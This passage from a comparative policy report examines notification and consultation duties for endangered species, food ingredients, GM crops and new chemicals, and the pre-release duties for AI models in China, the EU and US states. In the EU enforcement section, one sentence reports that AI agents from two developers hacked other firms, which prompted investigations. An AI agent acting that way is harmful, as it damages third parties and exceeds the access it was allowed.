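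A count of stopped projects leaves out costs like these. Glen, Wahlberg and colleagues (2016) had "no reason to doubt" Malcom and Li's main findings, but they stated their objection in their title, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*.

The records also leave out projects that an agency judged to have no effect and never sent in, so nobody knows the uptake of section 7 either. The marine service's data allow a partial check, because they record what each agency proposed for each species and what the service then decided. Agencies proposed "no effect" 4,742 times in cases that reached the service, presumably often because the same project might affect some other species. The service expected a possible effect in 1,071 of these, or 23 per cent, and found jeopardy in 55. The error rate may differ for projects that the service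 never saw, but these figures suggest that agencies miss some serious cases when they apply even a low trigger alone.

Evans and colleagues report that agencies underestimated the harm in 71 per cent of disagreements, but their table of findings for individual species shows about 11,100 overestimates and 3,500 underestimates. They may have calculated the percentage per consultation instead of per species. The most serious errors are easier to interpret. In 22 consultations, an agency had concluded that its project would not harm a species that the service thought it would jeopardise.

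The study also attributes 159 unnecessary formal consultations to agencies that overestimated the effects of work on waterways, such as dredging and flood control. The Army Corps of Engineers, which consults the marine service about six times as often as any other agency, was one of the main sources.

### Whether consultation changes projects

Consultation changes some projects. In 2013 the Corps drew up a voluntary conservation plan for three species on the lower Mississippi. Five months later it committed to the plan's measures during a consultation on flood control and shipping, and the Fish and Wildlife Service found no jeopardy. Li thinks agencies have partly learnt to propose less harmful projects, which would reduce jeopardy findings without weakening protection.

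Li also told Congress that nearly 93 per cent of consultations had avoided formal consultation through cooperation. That overstates the effect, because many of those projects probably posed little danger anyway. The records show the outcome of each consultation, but not how the agency would have built the project without it.

Better evidence comes from the 123 consultations that Evansen and colleagues read in full, all about Corps projects that could affect sea turtles in Florida. In about 80 per cent of the formal cases, weighted by the number of turtle species involved, the opinion included measures to reduce the harm. Formal consultation therefore usually added conditions, though it almost never stopped a project.

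Some of the scrutiny was thin, however. The Fish and Wildlife Service's South Florida office had approved some informal requests by putting a sticker on the requesting agency's letter, without recording any analysis. Only one of the 25 informal consultations in the service's random sample had such a sticker, so this was probably not its usual practice. Many of the service's formal opinions repeated standard wording from the official handbook where they should have analysed cumulative effects. Others were padded with irrelevant material, including more than 20 pages about a shorebird, only one paragraph of which was relevant. A biologist at the service said it included such material to guard against lawsuits.

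The worst omission was the harm that the services had already permitted. Six of the seven biologists the researchers spoke to said they kept or tried to keep a running total of this harm, but only three of the 123 consultations used one. A service could therefore approve a hundred docks, each judged harmless on its own, without assessing their combined effect on the turtles.

Better projects alone also can't easily explain the fall in jeopardy findings. Two consultations produced 63 per cent of the 350 findings from 1987 to 1991, but the rest still produced about 130, compared with only two findings in the later, larger set. The marine service found jeopardy in 1.5 per cent of its formal consultations, about fifty times the rate at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Evans and colleagues suggest that it has more time for each case and more often assesses small, separate populations, which are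 easier to jeopardise. Li told Congress that the Fish and Wildlife Service, with a shrinking budget and under political pressure, may have approved projects that it should have changed further.

### Changes to the American rules

Governments have repeatedly tried to let agencies do more of this assessment themselves. One such rule took effect on 15 January 2009, but the next administration withdrew it on 4 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Consultation Regulations of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*. The rule was in force too briefly to show whether agencies would have consulted less.

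More recent disputes concern what the services must take into account. *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (Ibrahim 2026) explains that a federal court in California struck out several parts of the consultation rules on 30 March 2026. One was the 2019 definition of a project's effects. Another let the services count promised safeguards without further proof of binding plans to carry them out. Residual risk under the GDPR raises the same problem of how to treat promised safeguards. The services had already proposed to reinstate the 2019 rules, including the parts the court rejected, and told courts they expected to finish the new rule by the end of 2026.

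The day after the ruling, the God Squad met for the first time in about thirty years. It voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico from certain requirements of the Act on national security grounds. Several groups have sued.

In July the services also repealed their definition of "harm", which had made it illegal to kill or injure protected animals by destroying their habitat. Environmental Science Associates' *An overview of the final rule rescinding the federal definition of harm* (2026) notes that Section 7 consultation remains in place. But the repeal may make consultation less attractive to developers. A project that follows the measures in a biological opinion can lawfully cause some harm to protected animals, and developers need this permission less if fewer kinds of harm are illegal. A bill before the House would also forbid the services to impose mitigation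 or offsets during consultation, which would remove much of their power to change a project.

### Australia leaves the first decision to the landholder

Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act) came into force in 2000. Anyone whose action is likely to have a "significant impact" on a threatened species must refer it to the federal government, which decides whether the action needs assessment and approval. The duty is stronger than the American one because it can lead to full authorisation, but those proposing an action first judge for themselves whether it meets the threshold for referral.

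The Australian trigger is also harder to apply. *Fast Tracking Extinction* (2018), a campaign report by the Australian Conservation Foundation, lists criteria for a significant impact, such as a long-term decrease in a population, a reduction in the area the species occupies, or disruption to its breeding. A farmer who wants to clear 50 hectares would have to predict how this would affect a cockatoo population that feeds across a whole district, whereas an American agency has to ask only whether the clearing may affect the birds.

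*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much clearing the government never saw. It combined satellite data on forest and woodland with maps of where 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and ecological communities occur, and counted any area that lost its trees within those mapped distributions as a loss of potential habitat. More than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, about the area of Scotland, were lost between 2000 and 2017. Landholders and developers had referred less than 7 per cent of this, according to the University of Queensland's *Threatened species habitat destruction shows federal laws are broken* (2019).

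The remaining 93 per cent was not necessarily illegal. "Potential habitat" is land where, according to the map, a species could live, and a particular wood may never have contained it. The law also applies only to significant impacts. It exempted some land already cleared and farmed before it came into force, and forestry under regional agreements with the states.

Because of these exceptions, a low share of referred land doesn't by itself prove low compliance. Suppose people referred 7 per cent of the cleared area, or about 540,000 hectares, and all of that land needed referral. Uptake would be 7 per cent if the law required referral for every hectare cleared, 14 per cent if it did so for half the area, and 70 per cent if for a tenth.

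A narrower count still points to a large gap. Martin Taylor of WWF-Australia (2020) included only land where threatened species were known or likely to occur, in New South Wales and Queensland from 2004 to 2017. Farming accounted for about 1,045,000 of the 1,194,000 hectares cleared, and only 1,499 hectares of the farm clearing followed a referral, about one hectare in 700. Imprecise maps can't plausibly explain that ratio. The exemption for existing farmland might explain a good part of it, but Taylor's figures don't show how much.

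The government has successfully prosecuted someone for destroying only half a hectare of a threatened ecological community, according to the Australian Conservation Foundation. But the Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2020 that the environment department's administration of referrals, assessments and approvals was not effective. Referral may not protect much habitat either. The Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) reports research in which threatened species kept losing habitat despite the assessments.

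### The reform of 2025

According to Alvites's *Key amendments to the Environment Protection Reform Act 2025*, Parliament passed the Act on 28 November 2025, after the Labor government negotiated changes with the Greens, and it received royal assent on 1 December. A related law, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, provides for a national environmental protection agency.

The reform changes the exemptions that made Ward and colleagues' figure hard to interpret. The Environmental Defenders Office's *Historic environment reforms* (2025) says the old exemption for continued use of land no longer covers certain clearing, including some in the Great Barrier Reef catchment and some of regrown vegetation. The law firm Pinsent Masons instead describes the exemption as removed, and says forestry under the regional agreements also loses its exemption.

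More clearing will now fall under the Act's ordinary trigger, but landholders will still have to judge whether the clearing has a significant impact. Referrals should rise if most of the unreferred clearing was exempt. If they stay low, it is more likely that farmers don't know about the duty or don't expect anyone to enforce it.

### Why one duty produces so many more consultations

Part of the difference comes from whom each law covers. Section 7 applies only to federal agencies, so an American farmer who clears private woodland without federal money or a federal permit has no duty to consult. Malcom and Li's figures therefore exclude the closest American counterpart to the Australian farmer. The agencies they include have legal staff and handle similar projects year after year. Swedish police forces, which also consulted more than other organisations, have the same advantages.

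The American duty also has a lower threshold. An official who can't rule out an effect has to contact the service, whereas an Australian landholder with the same doubts may decide that the effect will probably be too small to trigger the duty. The low American threshold brings in many harmless projects, which the services can handle only because most take little work. If every case had needed formal consultation, the Fish and Wildlife Service would have had to write about thirteen times as many biological opinions.

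This informal route saves time and probably also makes agencies more willing to consult. An agency that uses it argues that its project is not likely to do harm and asks the service to agree, which is much easier than making the admission of an uncontrolled high risk that Article 36 of the GDPR requires. The informal route also lets the regulator correct optimistic judgements. Agencies told the marine service about 68,900 times that a project was not likely to harm a particular species, and the service found that harm was likely in 2,410 of those cases. That is only 3.5 per cent, but it includes 164 findings of jeopardy, and those agencies would have had no reason to consult under a residual-risk trigger.

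Lawsuits give American agencies another reason to consult. In 1978 the Supreme Court temporarily halted the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a fish called the snail darter. Conservation groups still sue often, and an agency's permit gives them a decision to challenge. Australian groups can also ask a court to stop unlawful clearing, but a farmer who decides against referral does not have to publish that decision, so the groups may not learn of it until the trees have been cleared.

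Landholders referred very little of the land they cleared, even though clearing is visible in satellite images and far easier to detect than a hospital's mistaken risk score. The images show where and when the trees disappeared, but an enforcement agency must also prove that the impact was significant and that no exemption applied. Under a simpler trigger, such as clearing more than a fixed area of mapped habitat, the images would provide most of the proof.

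## Food ingredients, modified crops and new chemicals: notifying before sale

Australian farmers usually don't refer harmful land clearing to the government, although the law requires it. By contrast, nearly all American developers of genetically modified crops reportedly consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about food safety, which is voluntary. Companies that make food ingredients may also approach the FDA voluntarily, but do so much less consistently. Notification is compulsory for new industrial chemicals.

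### How a company clears its own ingredient

A 1958 law requires a company to get the FDA's approval before it uses a new food additive. Congress exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the exemption was meant for familiar ingredients, but that companies now also use it to sell substances that have had no formal review.

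Suppose a company wants to put protein from a little-known bean in its snack bars. It compiles a dossier on the protein's identity, manufacture and safety, and on how much of it people would eat. JD Supra's *The Changing Landscape of U.S. Food Additive Regulation* explains that companies often have a panel of experts review the dossier. The company must be reasonably certain that the protein will do no harm, which is also the standard for additives. The evidence must be public, and experts must generally accept it. If the company decides that the protein meets these requirements, it can start selling the bars without telling the FDA.

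This is self-classification, and the company also has a say in who advises it. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* describes research on decisions from 1997 to 2012. Panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultancy made 64.3 per cent of the decisions, and employees of one or the other made the rest.

Since 1998 companies have also been able to send the FDA a GRAS notice and ask for its view. The FDA's economic analysis of a proposed new rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, reports that by March 2025 the agency had accepted 1,309 notices for review and closed 1,215. Of the closed notices, the FDA had no questions about 961, found the evidence insufficient in 23, and stopped reviewing the other 231 at the company's request.

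Companies withdrew notices ten times as often as the FDA rejected them. Some companies probably wanted to collect more data and try again. But a company that expects a rejection can withdraw its notice and go on selling the ingredient on its own judgement.

### Estimating how many substances were never notified

The most widely used estimate, from a 2011 study, is that companies had put about 1,000 substances into human food without notifying the FDA. The study drew on interviews with people in the food industry and on public notices and reports. The estimate excludes ingredients in common use before 1958 and flavourings cleared by the expert panel of the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association. Neltner, who co-wrote the study, later said the number could be as low as 500, according to Food Safety News' *Ingredients many routes to the nutrition label* (2012).

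The FDA treats 1,000 as a minimum and assumes there could be up to 3,000 such substances in human and animal food. Its main estimate is the midpoint, 2,000. The table compares the 1,309 notices with each of these figures. The last row adds 1,740 flavourings that the trade association's panel has cleared but FDA regulations do not authorise.

| Substances assumed never notified | Notices as a share of the total |
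|---|---|
| 500 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 30% |
| 3,740, including flavourings | 26% |

These shares are rough because one substance can have several notices, and a company may have withdrawn a notice but kept selling the ingredient. They also do not measure compliance, because notification was voluntary.

The flavourings make a large difference. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Did Pew Health Group Find in its Review* (2012) reports that more than 10,000 chemicals were allowed in human food in January 2011. Manufacturers or the flavour panel had approved over 3,000 of them. FDA regulations now authorise 1,256 of the flavourings the panel has cleared, and prohibit 20.

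The FDA has also estimated that companies make 82 new decisions a year, of which it reviews 64 and never sees 18, according to *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber those FDA reviews* (Neltner and Maffini, 2023). On these figures, companies notify the FDA of 78 per cent of their new decisions. Neltner and Maffini dispute the estimate and think the unreported decisions may be the majority.

The FDA's two estimates, 18 unreported decisions a year and 2,000 in total, are hard to reconcile. At 18 a year, companies would have made about 950 between 1958 and 2011, close to the study's 1,000, and about 1,200 by 2025. A total of 2,000 would require an average of 30 a year since 1958.

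The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched public records, company websites and trade journals for chemicals on sale without a notice. Its report, *Generally Recognized as Secret*, gives 275 apparent cases from 56 companies. *Secret GRAS*, a newer count by the Environmental Working Group that draws on food labels, lists 111. Both counts are minimums, because researchers can find only what companies have advertised or named on a label.

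### Why companies notify, or don't

The paperwork is fairly cheap. The FDA expects a notice to take about 180 hours, or about $12,000 at the wage it uses, though any new safety studies would cost more. Delay and publicity are probably stronger deterrents. A company that decides for itself that an ingredient is safe can start selling at once, without showing competitors its plans or risking a public letter in which the FDA says its evidence is too weak.

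A company that notifies the FDA about an ingredient can show customers the agency's "no questions" letter. A large food manufacturer buying the ingredient has good reason to want the letter, since it could face a costly recall if the ingredient proved unsafe. Demand from such customers probably explains many of the notices, which no law required.

Makers of food packaging have another incentive. They can use a separate notification system for substances that touch food, where a successful notification covers only the manufacturer or supplier named in it. The FDA says companies generally prefer this system because it gives them market exclusivity, and that they rarely send GRAS notices for packaging. A "no questions" letter gives less advantage because competitors can rely on it if they use the same substance in the same way.

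Industry defends self-determination mainly by arguing that the safety standard is the same whoever applies it. A defender of the system told Food Safety News that most of the substances were old ingredients in new uses, and that the FDA knew of all but a few. PetfoodIndustry reports that the American Feed Industry Association also warns against ending the pathway, which the association says has helped provide safe animal feed for decades.

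The FDA's examples weaken this defence. It says it learned of problems with several products, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the cannabis compound delta-8 THC and tara flour, only after they were on sale. Tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, was in a frozen meal linked to hundreds of illnesses in 2022. The FDA declared it unsafe two years later, according to *New York Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act*, a page by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest. These cases show that the same standard can give bad results when a company applies it alone, but not how often that happens.

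### The 2026 proposal to require notices

On 10 August 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced a rule that would make GRAS notices compulsory. The department is accepting comments until 9 December. FDA officials were still presenting the rule as a proposal at a webinar in October, according to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026).

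The proposed rule would require a company to notify the FDA about an ingredient but would let it sell the ingredient during the review. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA would have 45 days to accept a notice and 180 days to evaluate it, with up to two 90-day extensions, so a full review could take 405 days. The FDA accepts that it has no authority to make companies wait for approval.

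The penalty for staying silent would also be weak. The FDA says it would consider a missing notice when choosing which substances to review, but it does not claim that the omission would by itself make a food illegal. It would also have to learn of the substance first. A company would still meet the requirement if the FDA found its evidence insufficient, but not if it withdrew its notice.

For ingredients already on sale, companies could send a short form with the substance's name, its uses and proof that it was on the market. They would not have to include safety data. The FDA expects about 6,740 of these forms and would publish them without reviewing the substances' safety. It allows two employees about 11 hours each to check a form before posting it, or roughly 70 years of staff time for all the forms. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), written for Consumer Reports, cites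 reports that the rule would probably overwhelm the FDA without more staff.

The FDA used to argue that compulsory notices would take too many resources, according to *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. *Self-GRAS No More?*, by the law firm AGG, expects a significant legal challenge to the rule. If the rule survives, companies would have 18 months from its effective date before they had to send full notices.

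New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill that covers ingredients already in use. Companies would have to give the state a safety report with exposure data and the scientific basis for their decision, according to Venable's *New York's Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026). The governor had not signed the bill by 10 August, when CSPI (2026) urged her to sign it.

### Genetically modified crops

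The FDA's 1992 policy on genetically modified crops makes the developer responsible for the safety of the food and invites it to consult the agency before sale. The developer sends a summary of its safety and nutritional data, usually comparing the new plant with conventional varieties. If the FDA's scientists are satisfied, the agency writes that it has no further questions, but it does not approve the crop. Since the first case, a slow-ripening tomato in 1994, the FDA has completed more than 150 consultations.

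In January 2001 the FDA said that, as far as it knew, developers had consulted it about every modified food crop then on the market. Outsiders can check this better than most claims about participation, because for many years most of these crops also needed clearance from the Department of Agriculture, which publishes its decisions. The FDA's records also include the modified maize, soya, cotton and rapeseed that cover most of the land planted with modified crops.

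The claim is less certain for gene-edited plants, many of which contain no genes from other species. The Department of Agriculture has exempted many of them from full review, so its records are less reliable for identifying what needs checking. In 2024 the FDA began offering developers of some lower-risk gene-edited plants a voluntary meeting instead of the full consultation.

Developers probably consult the FDA mainly because they want to export. Japan, the European Union and other importers require their own approval of modified crops, so a developer that wants to sell there must produce much of the same safety data anyway. Consulting the FDA then takes little extra work, and a foreign regulator may ask why a company skipped the review in its home country.

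Grain buyers have similar interests, because elevators and ships mix harvests from many farms. In late 2013 China began rejecting American maize shipments that contained a Syngenta variety it had not approved. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims by farmers and others. The case shows how much a developer can lose when a government objects to a crop already in the grain supply. Syngenta had completed its FDA consultation, though, so the case doesn't show what happens to a company that skips one.

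The threat of a binding rule explains less of why developers consult. The FDA's 2001 proposal would have required notice at least 120 days before sale, but the agency never finalised it. Developers had consulted before the proposal and kept doing so after it stalled. The FDA's existing powers may matter more, since it can treat an unsafe new protein as an unapproved additive and act against food that contains it. But ingredient makers face the same threat and often don't notify the agency. They can sell a small quantity to a few customers, whereas a major crop is very hard to keep out of public view or to recall.

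The 2026 GRAS proposal would give crop developers another incentive to consult the FDA. A completed consultation could exempt them from sending a GRAS notice, unless the FDA's published documents called for one.

High uptake doesn't guarantee a thorough review. In *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* (2003), CSPI examined 14 of the consultations. The FDA had asked for more data in six, and in three of those the developer did not provide it. The sample is small and old, but the weakness is built into the system, because an agency that relies on voluntary consultation has little power to demand data. Voluntary testing of AI models could have the same problem.

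### New industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, but not food, drugs or pesticides. A company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the official inventory must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. The inventory lists more than 86,000 substances, about half of them in current use. Some entries are confidential, but a company that genuinely intends to make a chemical can ask the EPA whether it is listed.

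A manufacturer must send a premanufacture notice for a new chemical even if it is sure the chemical is harmless. The notice describes the chemical's structure, uses, expected production and likely exposure, and includes any test data the company has.

The EPA received about 32,000 new-chemical submissions between 1979 and 2005, or more than 1,200 a year, according to a 2005 GAO report. It acted to reduce risks in about 3,500 cases. Only about 15 per cent of notices contained health or safety test data, because the law did not require companies to test a chemical before notifying the EPA. The agency often had to predict a chemical's effects from similar substances.

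By the early 2020s the EPA was receiving only a few hundred full notices a year. Companies may have developed fewer chemicals, moved production abroad or made more use of exemptions, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that more of them were breaking the law. The fee for a full notice also rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in 2018 and $37,000 in 2024, with discounts for small businesses.

The biggest legal change came in 2016. Until then, a company could start production after 90 days if the EPA had not acted. Now the EPA must decide whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and production cannot start until the EPA has decided. If the EPA lacks enough information, it must restrict the chemical or require more data. The duty is still called notification, but in practice it is close to authorisation.

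The new system has caused long delays. The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. The EPA can extend a review to 180 days and may have to refund the fee if it misses its deadline, but the company still has to wait for the review to finish. Under the old system, the company could start selling the chemical if the EPA didn't act in time.

A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA is supposed to review in 30 days, faster than a full notice. In the years after 2016, the number of exemption applications was of the same order as the number of full notices. A company could keep production within that limit to avoid the full review, as with housing estates just below the limit for screening. But the EPA still sees the application, and in 2024 it made PFAS, a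 group of very persistent chemicals, ineligible for the exemption.

Companies need no advance review for certain polymers. They decide for themselves whether a polymer qualifies and keep records. This exemption works much like GRAS self-determination, although the criteria are more specific and companies report to the EPA after the first year of production.

### A list, or a reason to come forward

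Checking whether a chemical is on the inventory is much easier than establishing whether an ingredient is generally agreed to be safe. A competitor, a customer or an inspector can check a chemical against the list, and importers must certify that their shipments comply with the law. To challenge a GRAS decision, an outsider would have to know that the ingredient was in use and then dispute the company's scientific judgement. Even if notices become compulsory, a company will still decide whether its ingredient is GRAS or needs approval as an additive.

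The three systems also reward companies differently. A crop developer that consults gets a letter it can show to grain buyers and foreign regulators, who might otherwise refuse its product. A chemical company gets permission to start production, but once production starts, the chemical joins the inventory and competitors can usually make it without filing a notice. The first company therefore pays for a review that also benefits its rivals, so without the legal duty it would often do better to wait for someone else to notify. An ingredient maker has to notify if its customers insist on an FDA letter, but can otherwise skip the notice and avoid the delay.

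## Legal duties before an AI model is released in China, the EU and US states

Lawmakers who want early notice of AI models have looked for triggers that are as easy to check as whether a chemical is on the official inventory. China's main trigger is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The EU and several American states use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

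By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (a value that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a developer can estimate the total. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and one with 400 billion parameters and the same text about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Only the larger model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and neither reaches the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

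| Duty | Who is covered | Who decides that | What goes to whom, and when | Must release wait? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | The provider, but local offices and app stores check | Security assessment to the local internet office, before launch | Yes | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
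| EU: notification | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The compute count; the Commission rules on objections | Notice to the Commission, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU: Code of Practice | Developers of such models that have signed the Code | As above | Safety framework and Model Report to the AI Office, the report by release | No | As above, for breaches of the Act itself |
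| EU: Article 6 exemption | Systems on the high-risk list that the provider considers low-risk | The provider | Entry in an EU database, before sale; the assessment only on request | No | €15 million or 3%, for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Compute and revenue | Public report at release; incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | $1 million per violation |
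| New York: RAISE Act | As in California | Compute and revenue | Public safety framework; incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois: 2026 act | Developers of frontier models | Criteria in the act | Public safety framework and outside evaluation; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | not given |

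### China: a number before launch

China has by far the largest count. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps, according to the national internet regulator's notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). The next table shows how the totals have grown. Its end-of-2024 figures are the end-of-2025 totals minus the 2025 additions given in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

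| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities, in the translation by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Providers apply this vague test themselves, but in practice the authorities expect a filing for almost any chatbot open to the public, so providers have little to decide.

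Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained its own chatbot. It first does its own assessment of the model under a technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard. It has to write at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those. It also has to test what the chatbot refuses to answer. Out of 300 forbidden questions, the chatbot may answer no more than 15, and out of 300 harmless ones, it may refuse no more than 15.

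The start-up sends the results to Beijing's internet office, along with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials review the file and test the chatbot with their own questions before the case goes to the national regulator. The start-up must also file its algorithm separately with the national regulator, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Beijing officials say they have cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Beijing had 325 completed filings by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

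A company needs only to register its app with the regulator's local office if the app uses a model that someone else has already filed. These registrations now outnumber new filings. In September and October 2026, companies registered 224 apps and completed 133 new filings.

China's filing duty is close to authorisation, because a start-up can't open its chatbot to the public until the authorities have accepted the filing. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, sounds more like notification, since it means putting something on record. The American system for new chemicals is also called notification but works more like authorisation.

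### How China checks, and whom it leaves out

Every live service must show the name of its model and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. Users and competitors can look up the number on the regulator's published list. App stores also check. In August 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, Apple removed around a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such apps needed a permit. Apple must also file its own services. In November 2026 it completed a filing that extends Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

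Even so, many products seem to have reached the public without a filing. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports much stronger enforcement on AI in late 2025. In the first phase of a clean-up campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules, according to results published in July 2026 (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026)). Three months later, the two official lists together had only 2,200 entries. Unless the campaign counted many products under a single filing, most of the 14,000 can't have been on either list. Some may not have needed to be, and many probably broke rules on content or labelling, so the figure is not a count of missed filings.

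The Interim Measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it only for its own research, or sell access only abroad, without filing it. The duty to file does not depend on how capable a model is. The tests mostly cover what the model says, including whether its answers are politically acceptable, so a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software could pass them all.

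### The EU: notice within two weeks

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. A model can enter this class in two ways, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Its capabilities can match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Or the European Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

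A developer whose model meets the first condition must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of knowing that it will, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Suppose a developer plans to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady rate over 90 days. It knows from this plan that the model will cross the threshold on day 30, so the two weeks start before then, probably before training begins. If they started only at the crossing, the notice would be due by day 44. According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

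The Commission should therefore learn of a large model months before its release. Ireland's data protection regulator had only about a month's notice of Google's Bard.

A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It has to send these arguments and supporting evidence with its notification, and if they don't convince the Commission, the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model. An AI developer that considers its model safe therefore still has to contact the Commission, whereas Article 36 of the GDPR doesn't require a company to consult the regulator if it judges that it has reduced the risks enough.

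Under the Act, a developer that has notified the European Commission may release its model without waiting for an answer, even if the Commission has not yet ruled on the developer's arguments. The duty to notify still applies if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, since the Commission's *General FAQ* includes open-source models with systemic risk.

### The Model Report

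The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, but it gives little detail about these duties. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

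A signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a company-wide safety framework and a Model Report for each model. The report covers what the model can do, which systemic risks the developer looked for, how it tested for them, which safeguards it added, and why it thinks the model is fit for release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version at once.

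A developer that has not signed the Code is expected to tell the AI Office how it will comply by other means. Developers submit these documents through the same secure platform whether or not they have signed, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Model Report has similar contents to a data protection impact assessment, but an AI developer that has signed the Code sends its report to the AI Office whatever it concludes, not only when it finds a high residual risk. The AI Office can therefore also read the assessments of developers that found no such risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor had to specially request the equivalent data protection assessments for its survey of EU institutions.

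### What the Commission can enforce

Developers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, but it could not punish them for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order safeguards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office still prefers what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and plans to use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

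The AI Office soon used one of its new powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the first test of the new powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

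Besides receiving information from developers, the AI Office has set up a confidential channel for people who work with them to report violations, and another for companies that build products on their models (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). These channels could reveal a missed notification, because an engineer at an AI company may well know how much compute a model took.

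No count of notifications appears to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but no official list seems to exist yet. In its account of the first year of these duties, the Commission mentions the information it received but does not give the number of notifications. According to Cornelißen, it also declined in September to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

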